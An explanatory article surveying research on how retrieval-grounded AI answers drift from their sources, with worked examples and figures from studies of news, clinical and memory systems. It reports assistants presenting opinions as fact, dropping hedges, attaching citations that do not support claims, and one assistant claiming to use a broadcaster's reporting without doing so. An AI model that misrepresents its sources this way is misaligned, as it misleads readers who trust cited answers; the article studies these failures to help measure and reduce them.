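# Attribution erosion and unsubstantiated expansion in retrieval-grounded answers

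## How an answer is tied to its sources, and two ways it drifts

A retrieval-grounded answer is written by a language model from documents in its input, usually with citations to them. Search engines that reply in prose work this way, as do assistants that answer questions about a company's files or a set of medical guidelines. Engineers call the method retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG. It lets the model use material newer or more specialised than its training data, and readers can check the answer against the documents.

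The answer can still drift from the documents while looking well sourced. In attribution erosion, it drops or weakens the record of who made a claim, how firmly they made it, or where. In unsubstantiated expansion, it adds details, scope, causes or inferences that the documents do not support. Both can happen without a made-up source or a statement that contradicts the documents, so a reader who glances at the citation may well find a real document on the right subject.

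### From question to cited answer

Before anyone asks a question, the system cuts its documents into short passages, called chunks, and a model turns each chunk into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. When a question arrives, the system converts it in the same way and retrieves the chunks with the closest embeddings. Another model may then reorder these chunks by their relevance to the question. The language model receives the best chunks, the question and some instructions, and writes an answer. Leung, Belbahri and colleagues (2025), in *Classifying and Addressing the Diversity of Errors in Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems*, built a pipeline with these stages to resemble the ones that companies run.

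Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Attribution Techniques for Mitigating Hallucinated Information in RAG Systems*, express the final step essentially as A = M(q, R), where the model M produces an answer A from a query q and a set of references R. M also draws on its parametric knowledge, meaning whatever it learned in training. Nothing in the output marks whether a word came from R or from training. As *LLMs, Reasoning and Plagiarism* (2026) puts it, the decoder "produces tokens, not citations" (tokens are the word fragments from which a model builds text).

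*Attribution, Citation, and Quotation* (Schreieder, Schopf and Färber, 2025), a survey of 134 papers, notes that standard RAG does not supply citations and that designers have to add a mechanism for them.

In *Verifiable by Construction*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) built a question-answering tool over four American clinical guidelines on heart disease, blood pressure, cholesterol and diabetes. A language model picks the relevant guideline sections by reading summaries of them, rather than by comparing embeddings. The answering model receives those sections and writes a short prose answer. After each clinical claim, it adds a marker that names a section and includes a short quote from it. The researchers tried 14 models on 222 questions, and most of the models attached a genuine word-for-word quote to over 90% of their claims.

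Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 attached a real quote to 98.0% of its claims, but the quotes fully supported only 37.1% of them. Most of the shortfall came from quotes that supported only part of a claim. Much of it also reflected a poor choice of quotes. When Zhang and colleagues searched the same guideline sections for better ones, the share of fully supported claims rose to 85.1%. A real citation to the right page is therefore weak evidence that the source supports the preceding sentence, though a bad quote doesn't prove that the documents lack support for it.

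### Three ways to produce a citation

Systems differ in when they attach evidence to an answer. In many, the model writes the citations together with the answer. Saxena, Padia and colleagues (2025) call this generation-time citation in *Generation-Time vs. Post-hoc Citation*. *GenProve* (2026), for example, has the model end every factual sentence with a tag that gives a document number, a sentence number and one of three relations: quotation, compression or inference.

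Instructions do not guarantee compliance, so some researchers enforce the citation format. In *Explicit Evidence Grounding via Structured Inline Citation Generation*, Yeginbergen, Wührl and colleagues (2026) attached a small rule-following program to the model. The program tracks whether the model is writing a claim, a document name or a quote, and permits only the tokens that fit. Inside a quote, the model can write only text from the cited document. This ensures that the quote appears in the document, but not that it supports the claim.

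Another approach is to select the evidence before writing. *Attribute First, then Generate* (Slobodkin, Hirsch et al., 2024) has the model copy out the relevant spans of the documents and group them into clusters, one for each sentence it plans to write. The model then writes each sentence from its cluster and the sentences before it, and the cluster becomes the citation. *SPIRE* (2026) uses a lighter selection step, in which the system labels every sentence or paragraph and the model returns only the labels of those it needs to answer the question.

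Selecting source spans before writing improves support on some tasks but not others. On long-form questions, an automatic checker judged 89.3% of sentences supported in the best prompted version of Slobodkin and colleagues' method, against 49.8% for a model that cited whole documents as it wrote. The cited text also shrank from about 2,150 tokens per sentence to 48. On summaries of several news articles, the model that cited whole documents did better, at 88.7% against 79.5% for the better of two prompted select-first versions. Comparing the methods this way somewhat favors whole-document citation, because a longer citation has more chances to contain the support. Selecting first narrows the text a model works from but doesn't control how the model uses it, so a model can select the right span and still write "is" where the span has "may".

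The remaining option is to add citations afterwards. The model writes its answer without any, and a separate pass searches for sources that support it. *MPR-CiteG* (2026) uses one prompt to write the answer and another to find the most relevant document for each sentence. The weakness is that some document is always the most relevant, even if none supports the sentence, so a sentence that the model wrote from its training can still get a plausible-looking citation.

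Even so, matching sources to an answer after it is written did well in the comparison by Saxena and colleagues, who ran nearly all their methods on one eight-billion-parameter model. On ALCE, a benchmark of questions that call for cited answers, the more elaborate matching method found 75% of the expected sources, while its counterpart that cites during generation found 37%. On the fact-checking benchmark FEVER, citing during generation was more accurate (94% against 75%) but covered far fewer of the expected sources (27% against 74%). In tests by Yeginbergen and colleagues, models usually located the right document more easily than the right span inside it. Both teams used small models. The larger models in Zhang and colleagues' test copy quotes almost flawlessly, but they still make claims that their sources only partly support.

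### What counts as support

Judging any of these citations requires a test of whether a passage supports a sentence. Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues (2021) proposed one, called Attributable to Identified Sources (AIS), in *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models*. A sentence s that makes sense by itself is attributable to a set of passages P if a generic hearer would, with a chosen level of confidence, affirm "According to P, s."

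Rashkin and colleagues' standard case is a passage that gives George Harrison's date of birth (25 February 1943) and the release date of his first solo album (November 1968). The sentence "George Harrison was 25 years old when his album 'Wonderwall Music' was released" counts as supported, although the passage never states his age. Support therefore allows inference, but how much is harder to pin down. A passage that lists the running times of three films supports a total for the *Lord of the Rings* trilogy only if the reader already knows that those three films make up the trilogy. Rashkin and colleagues told their annotators to apply the test strictly and to assume nothing beyond what the text conveys.

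Most sentences in an answer do not stand alone, and the full definition deals with that. "He was 25 years old" means nothing definite until the reader knows who "he" is and which moment is in question. Before testing such a sentence, one replaces it with its explicature: a paraphrase with the same truth conditions that a reader can understand without the surrounding conversation. The full test then has four conditions:

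1. The system supplies the passages P along with the sentence.
2. The sentence is interpretable in its context.
3. Its explicature is a declarative sentence that stands on its own once the reader knows the time of speaking.
4. The hearer would affirm "According to P" followed by the explicature.

In the human evaluation, annotators first judged whether they could understand the output without seeing the source, because people who have the source in front of them tend to fill the gaps in a vague sentence. They then saw the source and decided whether it supported all of the information in the output. They answered "no" if the wording was misleading, context was missing or a detail had changed even slightly.

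Context is especially important when checking attribution, because an earlier sentence may identify the speaker. If an answer opens with "The minister listed several worries" and continues "One was that the bridge may be unsafe", readers can tell that the worry about the bridge is the minister's. A check that looked at the second sentence alone would wrongly flag the attribution as lost.

Entailment is a related but stricter notion. One text entails another when anyone who accepts the first must accept the second. Automatic checkers often use models trained to recognise entailment as a stand-in for the AIS test. The two usually agree, but they can differ on reported speech.

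### The bridge

Suppose a newspaper article contains one sentence that bears on a user's question, and three systems answer from it.

| | Wording |
|---|---|
| Source | "The minister said the bridge may be unsafe after the flood." |
| Eroded answer | "The bridge is unsafe after the flood." |
| Expanded answer | "The minister said the bridge may be unsafe after the flood and will close." |
| Faithful paraphrase | "The crossing could be dangerous following the flooding, according to the minister." |

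The paraphrase passes the test although it shares few words with the source, while the two faulty answers reuse most of the source's wording. Any score that counts shared words is therefore unreliable here.

The eroded answer omits the minister and the hedge (a word that limits certainty, here "may"), so it presents an official's reported worry as a fact about the bridge. Each loss can also happen alone. "The minister said the bridge is unsafe" attributes a firmer claim to the minister than they made. "The bridge may be unsafe after the flood" keeps the doubt but drops the speaker, and in such cases a source can support a claim without entailing it. Many readers would accept that "according to the article" the bridge may be unsafe. Strictly, the source does not entail this, because a reader can accept that the minister said it and still think the minister is wrong.

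The expanded answer keeps the attribution to the minister and the word "may", but adds a claim about a closure. The claim could be read as the minister's announcement or as the answer's own prediction, and the source contains neither. The addition sounds natural because unsafe bridges do tend to close. Expansion can also widen a claim without adding a clause. For example, "The minister said the region's bridges may be unsafe after the flood" applies a remark about one bridge to many.

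The example also shows the difference between faithfulness, which is agreement with the source, and factual correctness. If engineers later condemn the bridge, the eroded answer turns out to be true, but the article still does not support it. If the reporter misheard and the minister was talking about a tunnel, the faithful paraphrase is false even though the article fully supports it. Rashkin and colleagues deliberately keep the two separate and leave the quality of the source to other measures. Leung and colleagues likewise count a model's reliance on its own knowledge instead of the retrieved documents as an error, even though that knowledge may be factual.

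### Where the boundary runs

Erosion removes or weakens the speaker, hedge or citation attached to a claim in the source. Expansion adds content that the source lacks, or widens what it has. Turning "may" into "is" counts as erosion because it removes a hedge. One could argue that it is expansion, since it makes the claim stronger, but it is more useful to classify a change by what happened to the source's content. If the source says only that the bridge may be unsafe after the flood, the answer "The bridge is unsafe after the flood and will close" erodes the claim by dropping the hedge and expands it by adding the closure.

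In either case, the source does not entail the resulting sentence, except that when only the citation disappears, the sentence may still follow from the document. It still fails the first condition of the AIS test, because the system has not supplied the passage and the reader cannot trace the claim.

Contradicting a source is a separate failure from adding to it. "The minister said the bridge is safe" conflicts with the article, whereas a claim about a closure adds something the article does not mention. The difference matters when interpreting error rates. *Auditing the Reliability of Multimodal Generative Search* (Samieyan Sahneh and Aiello, 2026) checked 11,943 claims that Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro made with YouTube videos as its cited evidence. Between 3.7% and 18.7% lacked support, depending on which of three AI judges assessed them. The usual faults were overstatement and details absent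 from the video, and contradiction was less common. *SHAM-Bench* (Huang and Lane, 2026) does not separate these faults, because it pools six human-annotated collections under a single "hallucinated" label. In one of those collections, RAGTruth, annotators highlighted both unsupported and contradicted text.

Drift is different from inventing a source. *LLMs, Reasoning and Plagiarism* points out that models with no documents to work from often make up references when users ask for them. In a drifted answer, the document exists, and the citation may even point to the right sentence.

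Finally, failed retrieval happens before the model writes anything. In one of Leung and colleagues' cases, a badly placed chunk boundary cut off the sentence that identified a travel company's new online booking platform. When asked what the platform was, the model answered that this was not specified. That answer was wrong about the full document but consistent with the passage the model received. Poor retrieval leads to drift only when the model fills the gap with information that isn't in the retrieved text.

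"Attribution erosion" and "unsubstantiated expansion" are descriptive labels, as the field has no standard terms for these failures. Researchers call the loss of a speaker or a hedge "attribution drift" (Hagar, Agustianto and Diakopoulos, 2025, *Not Wrong, But Untrue*), "claim laundering" (Park, Yang and Vaniushkina, 2026, *What Breaks When Facts Become Stories?*), "factwashing" (Kwon, 2026, *FACTWASH*) or "attribution stripping". Names for unsubstantiated expansion include "unsupported addition", "invented addition", "overgeneralisation" and "interpretive overreach". These categories only partly overlap. Kwon's "factwashing" also covers the loss of a date, and the "overstated" label in Samieyan Sahneh and Aiello's audit covers both exaggerated certainty, which is erosion, and exaggerated scope, which is expansion.

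## Attribution erosion: losing the speaker, the doubt or the citation

When an answer drops a speaker, a hedge or a citation, the remaining words often all come from the source, so the reader sees no odd name or figure that might raise suspicion. Most large studies count erosion together with other sourcing faults, so their headline numbers are weaker evidence of how often it happens than they seem.

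### Losing the speaker

Before: "A senator said at a hearing that the app endangers national security."
After: "The app endangers national security."

As with the minister's remark about the bridge, the first sentence does not entail the second. Verbs such as "claimed", "warned" and "believes" work the same way. A few verbs, which linguists call factive, do commit the writer to what is reported. "The senator discovered that the app copies users' contacts" commits the writer to the copying as well as the discovery, so an answer could drop the senator without going beyond the source.

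A citation cannot replace the speaker's name. If a newspaper states in its own voice that a bridge is 200 metres long, a link to the newspaper is enough attribution. If the newspaper quotes a senator making a claim, it vouches only that the senator said it, so the answer must also name the senator. A link alone can mislead readers, who will assume that the newspaper stands behind the claim.

Many real examples come from *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), a study that the BBC led with the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters. In late May and early June 2025, 22 broadcasters from 18 countries put the same 30 news questions to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity, in 14 languages. With each question, they asked the assistant to use the broadcaster's own reporting where possible. Journalists rated 2,709 answers on several criteria,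 marking each as having no issues, some issues or significant issues.

When Czech Radio asked what NATO does, Copilot wrote that membership "provides the best security guarantees in modern history". That was an opinion that a politician, Alexandr Vondra, had given in an interview. When asked how Donald Trump had calculated his tariffs, Copilot repeated the White House's explanation as fact, although several economists had refuted it.

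The study's companion, the EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants Toolkit* (2025), lists misattributed opinions as a separate type of failure. Copilot credited the German broadcaster ZDF with an analysis linking climate change to the Los Angeles fires, when the claim came from Clair Barnes, a researcher at Imperial College London. Gemini listed the Swedish broadcaster SVT among the critics of the Hungarian politician Viktor Orbán, although the criticism was not SVT's own. Both answers credited the outlet that reported a view instead of the source who expressed it. Perplexity kept the speaker but omitted important context, quoting a "commentator" without mentioning that this was a cousin of the US vice president, JD Vance.

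Four of the study's ratings bear on drift, though only one comes close to measuring a lost speaker.

| What the journalists rated | Answers with a significant issue | Range across broadcasters | What it captures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Telling opinion from fact | 6% | 1–17% | Lost or wrong speakers |
| Sourcing | 31% | 14–51% | Lost or misplaced citations, mixed with poor choices of source |
| Direct quotes (answers with quotes only) | 12% | 2–25% | Altered, invented or misattributed quotes |
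| Editorialising (answers using the broadcaster's content) | 6% | 2–15% | Opinions added by the assistant, a form of expansion |

The 6% for opinion and fact probably understates the risk for contested subjects, because it is a share of all answers, including those to questions that call for no opinion, such as how many countries will host the 2026 World Cup. In the BBC's own tests, the share of answers with this problem fell from 12% in December 2024 to 3% about six months later, although the questions and some product versions changed in between.

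Some answers keep part of the attribution. Hagar and colleagues found models writing that something "is seen as" this or that, without saying who saw it that way. The phrase is still a hedge, since it reports a view without endorsing it. Strictly speaking, it also follows from the source, because if a senator sees an app as a threat, then somebody does. A sentence like this could therefore pass an entailment test. But a careful editor would send it back, because readers will probably take the view for a widely held opinion when the source may contain only one politician's remark, and they have no name to help them weigh it.

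### Three tools and 300 documents about TikTok

The "is seen as" examples come from a small study of erosion in a task similar to a reporter's work. Hagar and colleagues gathered 300 documents on the legal fight over banning TikTok in the United States: 150 news articles, 145 legal documents and five academic papers. They wrote five questions. The broadest asked for the dominant arguments for a ban, and the narrowest asked for the arguments in one Supreme Court case, with testimony, data and page numbers. They put each question to three tools, giving them 10, 100 or 300 documents.

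ChatGPT, running GPT-5, retrieved material from an uploaded collection and accepted at most 100 documents, so the researchers did not test it on the largest set. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro received all the documents in its prompt. NotebookLM, also from Google, retrieved passages and cited them in its answers. One researcher then read every response sentence by sentence and marked hallucinations, which included unsupported interpretation as well as invented facts.

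Twelve of the 40 responses (30%) contained at least one hallucination. The rate was 40% for both ChatGPT and Gemini, and 13% for NotebookLM. Most errors were interpretive. The models seldom made up people or numbers, but several hallucinations contained fabricated quotes.

One common error was expansion, in which the tools described a document in ways it did not support, such as claiming that an article was "written for a general audience". The other was erosion, in which they presented a senator's opinion from a hearing as an uncontested statement about TikTok's dangers, or a worry quoted in a news article as their own assertion. Both errors appeared in tools that retrieve passages and in the one that reads everything at once. The researchers conclude that names and facts in such answers are likely to be accurate, and that journalists should concentrate on checking who made each claim and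 whether the document argues it.

Hagar and colleagues do not report how many responses had each kind of error, so the 30% rate covers all hallucinations. The rate for erosion alone must be lower, unless the annotator missed some cases.

The paper's response counts for ChatGPT and Gemini appear to be swapped. The methods section lists 10 responses for ChatGPT and 15 for each of the other tools, but the results list 6 flawed responses out of 15 for ChatGPT and 4 out of 10 for Gemini. Correcting the swap would leave both rates at 40%. The paper's hallucination figures also suggest a swap. Five hallucinations made up 14% of the total, which implies about 36 in all. Flawed responses contained an average of 4 hallucinations for Gemini, 3 for NotebookLM and 1.5 for ChatGPT. If Gemini had six flawed responses and ChatGPT four, the total is exactly 36, whereas the printed counts give 31. In that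 case, two thirds of all the hallucinations came from six Gemini responses.

The study's limits are more serious than this slip. It covers one topic, and a single annotator made every judgment, so nobody knows how often a second reader would have agreed. The tools date from July and August 2025. NotebookLM's 13% is 2 flawed responses out of 15, and two more would have doubled it. Hagar and colleagues credit NotebookLM's citations for its better result, which is plausible, but the three tools differ in too many other ways for the comparison to show that citations made the difference. The researchers describe their findings as directional.

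### Losing the doubt

Before: "The supplement may lower blood pressure."
After: "The supplement lowers blood pressure."

A claim that something may be true does not entail that it is true, so dropping "may" turns a hypothesis into a finding. "May" can also express permission, and models can overstate that too. If a source says "Doctors may offer the drug to patients over 65," changing "may" to "should" turns a choice left to the doctor into an instruction. In medical guidelines, the two words often separate a weak recommendation from a strong one, and researchers have counted this kind of overstatement in clinical answers.

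A source can express doubt as a probability, which an answer can drop while still hedging. After the 2025 earthquake in Myanmar, the US Geological Survey's forecasting model gave a 35% probability that between 10,000 and 100,000 people had died. In the EBU study, Gemini wrote that the Survey had initially estimated that the death toll "could exceed 10,000". This names the speaker and includes a hedge, but the reader no longer knows how likely the Survey thought this was. Perplexity gave the range and added that the figures lacked official confirmation. That was the wrong hedge because it made a computer forecast sound like a count of deaths that officials had yet to confirm.

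The journalists in that study did not rate lost hedges separately, so the study doesn't show how often hedges were lost. But the EBU toolkit lists an over-confident tone as a failure, and several broadcasters complained of it. One BBC journalist wrote that the assistants would not give the simple and accurate answer "we don't know". Of all 3,113 questions, including extra ones that some broadcasters added, the assistants declined to answer only 17.

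### How one rewrite turns hearsay into fact

Erosion gets worse when one model's output becomes another's source. A model that summarises a summary has no access to the original, so it cannot restore a hedge that the first summary dropped, and it may drop more. Hypothetically, if each rewrite preserved 90% of the remaining hedges, about 59% would survive five rewrites. Researchers have closely studied the first step, from original to summary.

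In *Manufactured Confidence*, Kwon (2026) examined the memory of AI agents, programs that carry out tasks over many steps or sessions. An agent cannot keep every conversation in view, so products such as mem0 and LangMem use a language model to extract "facts" from the conversation and store them. Kwon gave both products a casual, tentative remark that a colleague named Alice had become an administrator of a computer system. Kwon tried five wordings of the remark, and both products stored a confident statement that Alice was an administrator every time. A simpler system that stored the conversation word for word kept the doubt. Kwon also tested mem0 with four different language models as the extractor, and each removed the hedge in at least four of the five cases.

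A third product, Zep, shows that the speaker and the hedge can disappear separately. Zep tries to reconcile new information with what it already holds. In tests with 12 invented people, it never turned "probably an admin" into a flat fact, but it turned rumours into flat facts in 11 of 12 cases. When a remark had a named or described source, it dropped the source every time. It kept the original wording but stored the confident version alongside it.

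The doubt was lost when the language model rewrote the text. It was still present in the embeddings that such systems use to find stored text. Kwon tested this with a probe, a simple classifier that tries to read a property directly from an embedding's numbers. The probe separated hedged statements from unhedged ones with a balanced accuracy of 1.00, meaning that it made no mistakes on either kind, even for people who were not in its training data. But adding a hedge moved the embedding less than adding "not" did, and a search for the closest embeddings does not reveal the difference between hedged and unhedged statements.

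Next, Kwon looked at what a model does with the stored sentence. An agent had to grant, deny or escalate requests for access, and its notes wrongly described Alice as an administrator. When the note was a flat assertion, all five models tested granted 81% of the requests. (The figure is identical across models because it reflects the mix of requests.) The wording changed the outcome a great deal:

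- When the note called Alice "probably" an administrator, the rate fell to between 0% and 40%, depending on the model.
- When the note attributed the flat claim to a user, four models stayed at or near 81%, and the fifth fell to 47%.
- "Reportedly" made no difference for four of the models, and the fifth still granted 68%.

Losing the hedge did more damage than losing the speaker when one model read another's notes, because most of the models ignored the speaker anyway. "Reportedly" is hard to classify because it signals both that someone else made the claim and that the writer has not confirmed it. The models mostly ignored the word, although journalists rely on it heavily.

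This can happen even when the original statement was true. In another test, Alice had been an administrator but lost the role in a conversation that the memory system did not receive. Both products kept the old remark as a plain fact in all four sessions that Kwon ran. The agent then wrongly granted 69% of requests with mem0's notes and 75% with LangMem's. When the correction appeared in the same session, both products updated their records and the agent granted none.

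Kwon also tried telling the extracting model to preserve the speaker's level of certainty. On hearsay, the instruction reduced wrongly granted requests from 45% to 10%, without weakening statements the speaker had made firmly. Stating the doubt in the sentence itself seems to work best. Attaching an "unverified" label to a confident sentence was less reliable because some models ignored the label.

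Kwon's scenarios are artificial and the samples are small, with many of the results based on 4 to 12 hand-built cases. The experiments also cover a single rewrite followed by reuse, not a chain of summaries. They show that one rewrite can remove a hedge completely, but not how quickly hedges disappear from ordinary documents over several rewrites.

### Losing the citation

Before: "Unemployment fell to 4% in May, according to page 3 of the labour ministry's bulletin."
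After: "Unemployment fell to 4% in May."

Here the answer keeps the claim, but the reader can no longer trace it. The effect is similar when an answer links to the ministry's home page, which is too broad to be of much use, or to page 9 of the bulletin, which deals with exports and does not support the claim.

The EBU toolkit contains examples of all three. Perplexity named five children of Vladimir Putin without a source. It cited the Canadian broadcaster CBC elsewhere in the answer, so readers might have thought the names came from CBC too. Other answers linked to home pages or to lists of search results. One Perplexity answer ended with 19 links but referred to only three in the text. ChatGPT gave detailed figures for Chinese exports and cited two pages, neither of which contained many of the numbers. The Finnish broadcaster Yle coined the term "ceremonial citations" for references that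 look like research but do not support the claim. Some of these are probably post-rationalised citations, which a model attaches to something it would have written anyway.

The study's best-known figure on citations is that 31% of answers had significant sourcing problems. *Largest study of its kind shows AI assistants misrepresent news content* (2025), the EBU's press release for the study, describes these as "missing, misleading, or incorrect attributions". In the full report, the category covers claims that the cited source does not support, answers with no sources, and false or uncheckable claims about where information came from. The journalists also objected to sources that were irrelevant, out of date or satirical. A good deal of the 31% is therefore citation erosion, but an answer that accurately reports a bad source can also count, so the figure does not show that nearly a third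 of answers lost track of who said what. The EBU does not give a full breakdown.

Gemini also accounts for much of it, with significant sourcing problems in 72% of its answers, against 24% for ChatGPT and 15% each for Copilot and Perplexity. Without Gemini, the overall figure would be about 18%. In 42% of its answers, Gemini gave no link to any specific page. In 54%, it made incorrect or unverifiable claims about its sources, typically by using a phrase like "according to" a broadcaster and then linking to another organisation or to nothing. No other assistant did this in more than 4% of answers. The EBU suspects that Gemini was responding to the request to use a broadcaster's reporting by claiming to use it without doing so. If so, people who ask the same questions without that request may see fewer of these claims.

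### Real pages, wrong citations

A much larger test asked whether cited web pages support the sentences that cite them. Seo, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Verified Misguidance*, took 11,200 questions from 28 communities on Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites, on subjects from medicine and law to programming. They put every question to ten models with web search, from five companies. They then tried to download each cited page and ended up with 761,495 citations that they could assess. A language model, GPT-4o-mini, rated each one from 1 to 5 in three respects, and a rating of 1 or 2 counted as a failure:

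- **Fidelity** is whether the citing sentence reflects the content of the page. It failed for 30.6% of citations.
- **Suitability** is whether that type of source is credible enough for the subject. A personal blog might do for a cooking question but not for a medical one. It failed for 27.1%.
- **Alignment** is whether the purpose of the page fits the question, which it does not if someone asks for a fact and gets an advertisement. It failed for 5.1%.

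Only fidelity concerns drift. An answer can report a poor blog post accurately, with the right speaker and every hedge in place, and still fail on suitability. Fidelity and suitability failures are also separate in practice. Seo and colleagues found that about 0.42% of citations failed in all three respects, the share expected if the three kinds of failure were unrelated. Some models did well on suitability but badly on fidelity, or the reverse. Only 8.0% of GPT-5's citations were to unsuitable sources, but 42.3% misrepresented their sources. Anthropic's Claude Haiku had the lowest fidelity failure rate, 12.3%, but 30.1% of its citations were to unsuitable sources.

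Even the fidelity figure mostly measures one form of erosion. The rating scale has intermediate levels for subtler distortions, such as the loss of an important qualifier, but few citations were rated between fully supported and not supported at all. The 30.6% therefore consists largely of citations attached to claims that the page does not contain, and it is a poor measure of how often models drop a speaker or a hedge. Zhang and colleagues found the opposite pattern in their clinical tool, where partial support was the main problem. The difference may arise because Zhang and colleagues tested each claim against a short quote, while Seo and colleagues tested it against a whole page, which is more likely to contain the missing part.

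In the study, between 71.3% and 96.1% of a model's responses contained at least one citation that failed in at least one respect. These rates mix all three kinds of failure, so they measure erosion even less well than the rates for single citations. They also rise with the number of citations, so a model that cites more will tend to look worse even if each of its citations is just as reliable. If each citation fails with probability p, and failures are independent, a response with n citations contains at least one failure with probability 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. Claude Sonnet's citations failed on fidelity 13.1% of the time, and its responses had 12.7 citations on average, for which the formula gives 83%. The observed figure for fidelity was 62.9%, presumably lower because failures cluster in some responses and because the number of citations varies.

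The automatic judge agreed well with people. On samples of 200 for each judgment, its Cohen's kappa with the majority of three human annotators was between 0.79 and 0.88, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The missing pages are a bigger worry, as the researchers could download only 58.3% of the distinct web addresses. Seo and colleagues argue that their failure rates are lower bounds, because forums often blocked the download and are among the most problematic sources. That argument is reasonable for suitability but weaker for fidelity, since a model can quote a forum post accurately.

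Depending on the model, between 2.1% and 15.5% of citations pointed to pages that were no longer accessible. One was a US government climate report on a website that had closed months earlier. The report was an excellent source, but for a reader who clicks the link, the effect is the same as a missing citation.

### What a citation does to the reader

These faults matter more if readers trust an answer simply because it has a citation, as an experiment by Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) suggests they do. In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, they report that 303 participants each asked ten questions of their own choosing on a purpose-built website in March 2024. ChatGPT answered in at most three sentences, and participants rated their trust in each answer from 1 to 10. Some participants saw answers with no citations, and others saw one or five. About half of those who saw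 citations got valid links, meaning links returned by a web search for the text of the answer. The rest got links chosen at random from other participants' questions.

Ding and colleagues report that participants trusted answers with citations more than answers without them, even when the citations were random, though they trusted random citations less than valid ones. Five citations earned no more trust than one, which suggests that people were reacting to the presence of a reference rather than the amount of evidence.

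Participants checked citations on only 193 of the 1,976 answers that had any, or just under 10%. Random citations lost their benefit when participants checked them. Those answers had an average rating of 7.55, not significantly different from the 7.73 for answers with no citation. People who checked also gave lower ratings in general, but they may have checked because they were already doubtful.

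The experiment does not measure erosion, and it probably makes bad citations look easier to catch than they are. It counted hovering over a citation number to see the web address as checking. That is enough to expose a link to a page on a completely different subject, but an eroded answer usually links to a page on the right subject, and often to the right page. To notice that the answer has left out the minister who made a claim, or the word "may", the reader has to open the page, find the passage and compare the wording. Journalists in the EBU study reported that checking a single answer this way could take several hours.

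## Unsubstantiated expansion: saying more than the source

A reader can catch a missing "may" by comparing one sentence with one passage. Catching an added detail takes more work, because the reader has to confirm that nothing supports it in the rest of the source or in any other document the model was given. Measured rates of expansion therefore depend heavily on how much of this material the checker reads, and the same answers can seem mostly unsupported or mostly sound.

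### Six forms

Suppose a system retrieves this passage: "In a study of 400 women over 60, those who took drug A regularly had fewer falls." An answer could go beyond it in at least six ways.

| Form | Answer |
|---|---|
| Added detail | "Women over 60 who regularly took 10 mg of drug A had fewer falls." |
| Wider scope | "Older people who took drug A regularly had fewer falls." |
| Association stated as a cause | "Drug A prevents falls in women over 60." |
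| Inference stated as fact | "Drug A had no serious side effects in women over 60." |
| Unsupported characterisation | "A landmark study found fewer falls among women over 60 who took drug A regularly." |
| Evidence about another entity | "Women over 60 who took drug B regularly had fewer falls." |

The claim about side effects mistakes missing information for a "no". Leung and colleagues saw the same mistake when they asked their system how much the company Green Fields had raised in December 2018. The retrieved text covered 2018 but didn't mention fundraising, and the model answered that the company had raised nothing. When they asked which stock exchange listed a certain retailer, the model answered the New York Stock Exchange, apparently because some irrelevant passages mentioned New York. The right response to both questions was that the documents didn't contain the answer.

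Deleting a qualifier is often enough to widen a claim. Without the word "women", the finding in the passage about drug A covers men too. *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research* (2025) compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original scientific texts. Most of the models widened the findings even when the prompt asked for accuracy, and DeepSeek, ChatGPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B did so in 26% to 73% of cases. In a direct comparison with summaries by people, the models' summaries had 4.85 times the odds of containing a broad generalisation. The paper describes this as "nearly five times more likely", which overstates the difference if people also overgeneralise fairly often. If people did so in 20% of summaries, for example, the models' rate would be about 55%, less than three times as high.

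The causal version goes wrong because women who take their pills regularly may also be healthier or more careful than those who don't. *The Knowledge-Reasoning Dissociation* (2025) tested whether models can tell when clinical evidence supports a causal claim. In one case, 8 of 20 wounds had completely healed by day 14, but without a comparison group, nobody could tell how many would have healed anyway. Models drew different conclusions from this evidence. They averaged 49% accuracy on the causal cases, although all but one scored at least 95% on the background knowledge required. A model that knows the difference between association and cause can evidently still miss it in a particular text, though newer models may well do better. Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2025) report a similar finding in *Medical Hallucination in Foundation Models and Their Impact on Healthcare*. Physicians audited the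 errors that remained after models reasoned step by step, and traced 64–72% of them to faulty reasoning about causes or time rather than gaps in knowledge.

### Fourteen models and four clinical guidelines

Zhang and colleagues, who built their clinical question-answering tool at Johns Hopkins University, counted several of these forms separately. They had GPT-4o mini write three questions about each of 74 subsections from the four guidelines, for a total of 222: one asking for a fact, one about a particular patient, and one about how to discuss a decision with a patient. One question asked how to classify the blood pressure of a 62-year-old man with obesity, diabetes and a reading of 145/90. All 14 models answered from the same retrieved sections, so differences between them come from the writing, not the search.

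The prompt asked for two or three short sentences, with a short quote for each claim, and the researchers checked the answers in four steps:

1. A language model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, picked out the sentences that made a checkable clinical claim. It left out common knowledge and statements that the guidelines had no answer.
2. A program checked whether a citation followed each claim.
3. The program looked for the quote in the cited section, allowing for small differences in formatting and for an ellipsis in the middle.
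4. DeepSeek V4 Flash read the question, the claim and its quotes, and judged whether the quotes supported all of the claim, part of it or none of it, or contradicted it.

| Share of claims that passed each step | Claude Opus 5 (658 claims) | GPT-5.4 (536 claims) |
|---|---|---|
| Has a citation | 98.0% | 99.8% |
| Has a genuine word-for-word quote | 98.0% | 98.3% |
| Quotes support at least part of the claim | 97.7% | 98.3% |
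| Quotes support the whole claim | 37.1% | 75.6% |

GPT-5 mini scored highest on the last step, at 78.3%, and GPT-4.1 mini scored lowest, at 13.2%, mainly because it left most of its claims without a valid quote. When the researchers ran everything two more times, Claude Opus 5 scored about 43% both times and GPT-5.4 scored 81% and 79%, so the gap between these two models is real, though the published figures are slightly low for both.

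Zhang and colleagues sorted the claims that the quotes did not fully support into four categories. An unsupported addition is a point that does not appear in the quote. Strength inflation makes a recommendation or finding firmer than it is in the quote, for example by changing "may consider" to "should". Scope inflation extends a statement about one group of patients to a larger group. A causal upgrade presents an association as a cause.

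| Shortfall | Claude Opus 5 | GPT-5.4 | All 14 models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsupported addition | 347 | 98 | 2,725 |
| Strength inflation | 40 | 14 | 293 |
| Scope inflation | 9 | 9 | 115 |
| Causal upgrade | 5 | 1 | 12 |

Additions make up 87% of the total. The judge found outright contradiction in only 2 of the 7,049 claims that had a genuine quote. Strength inflation usually removes a hedge, which makes it a form of attribution erosion, so only the other three categories measure expansion.

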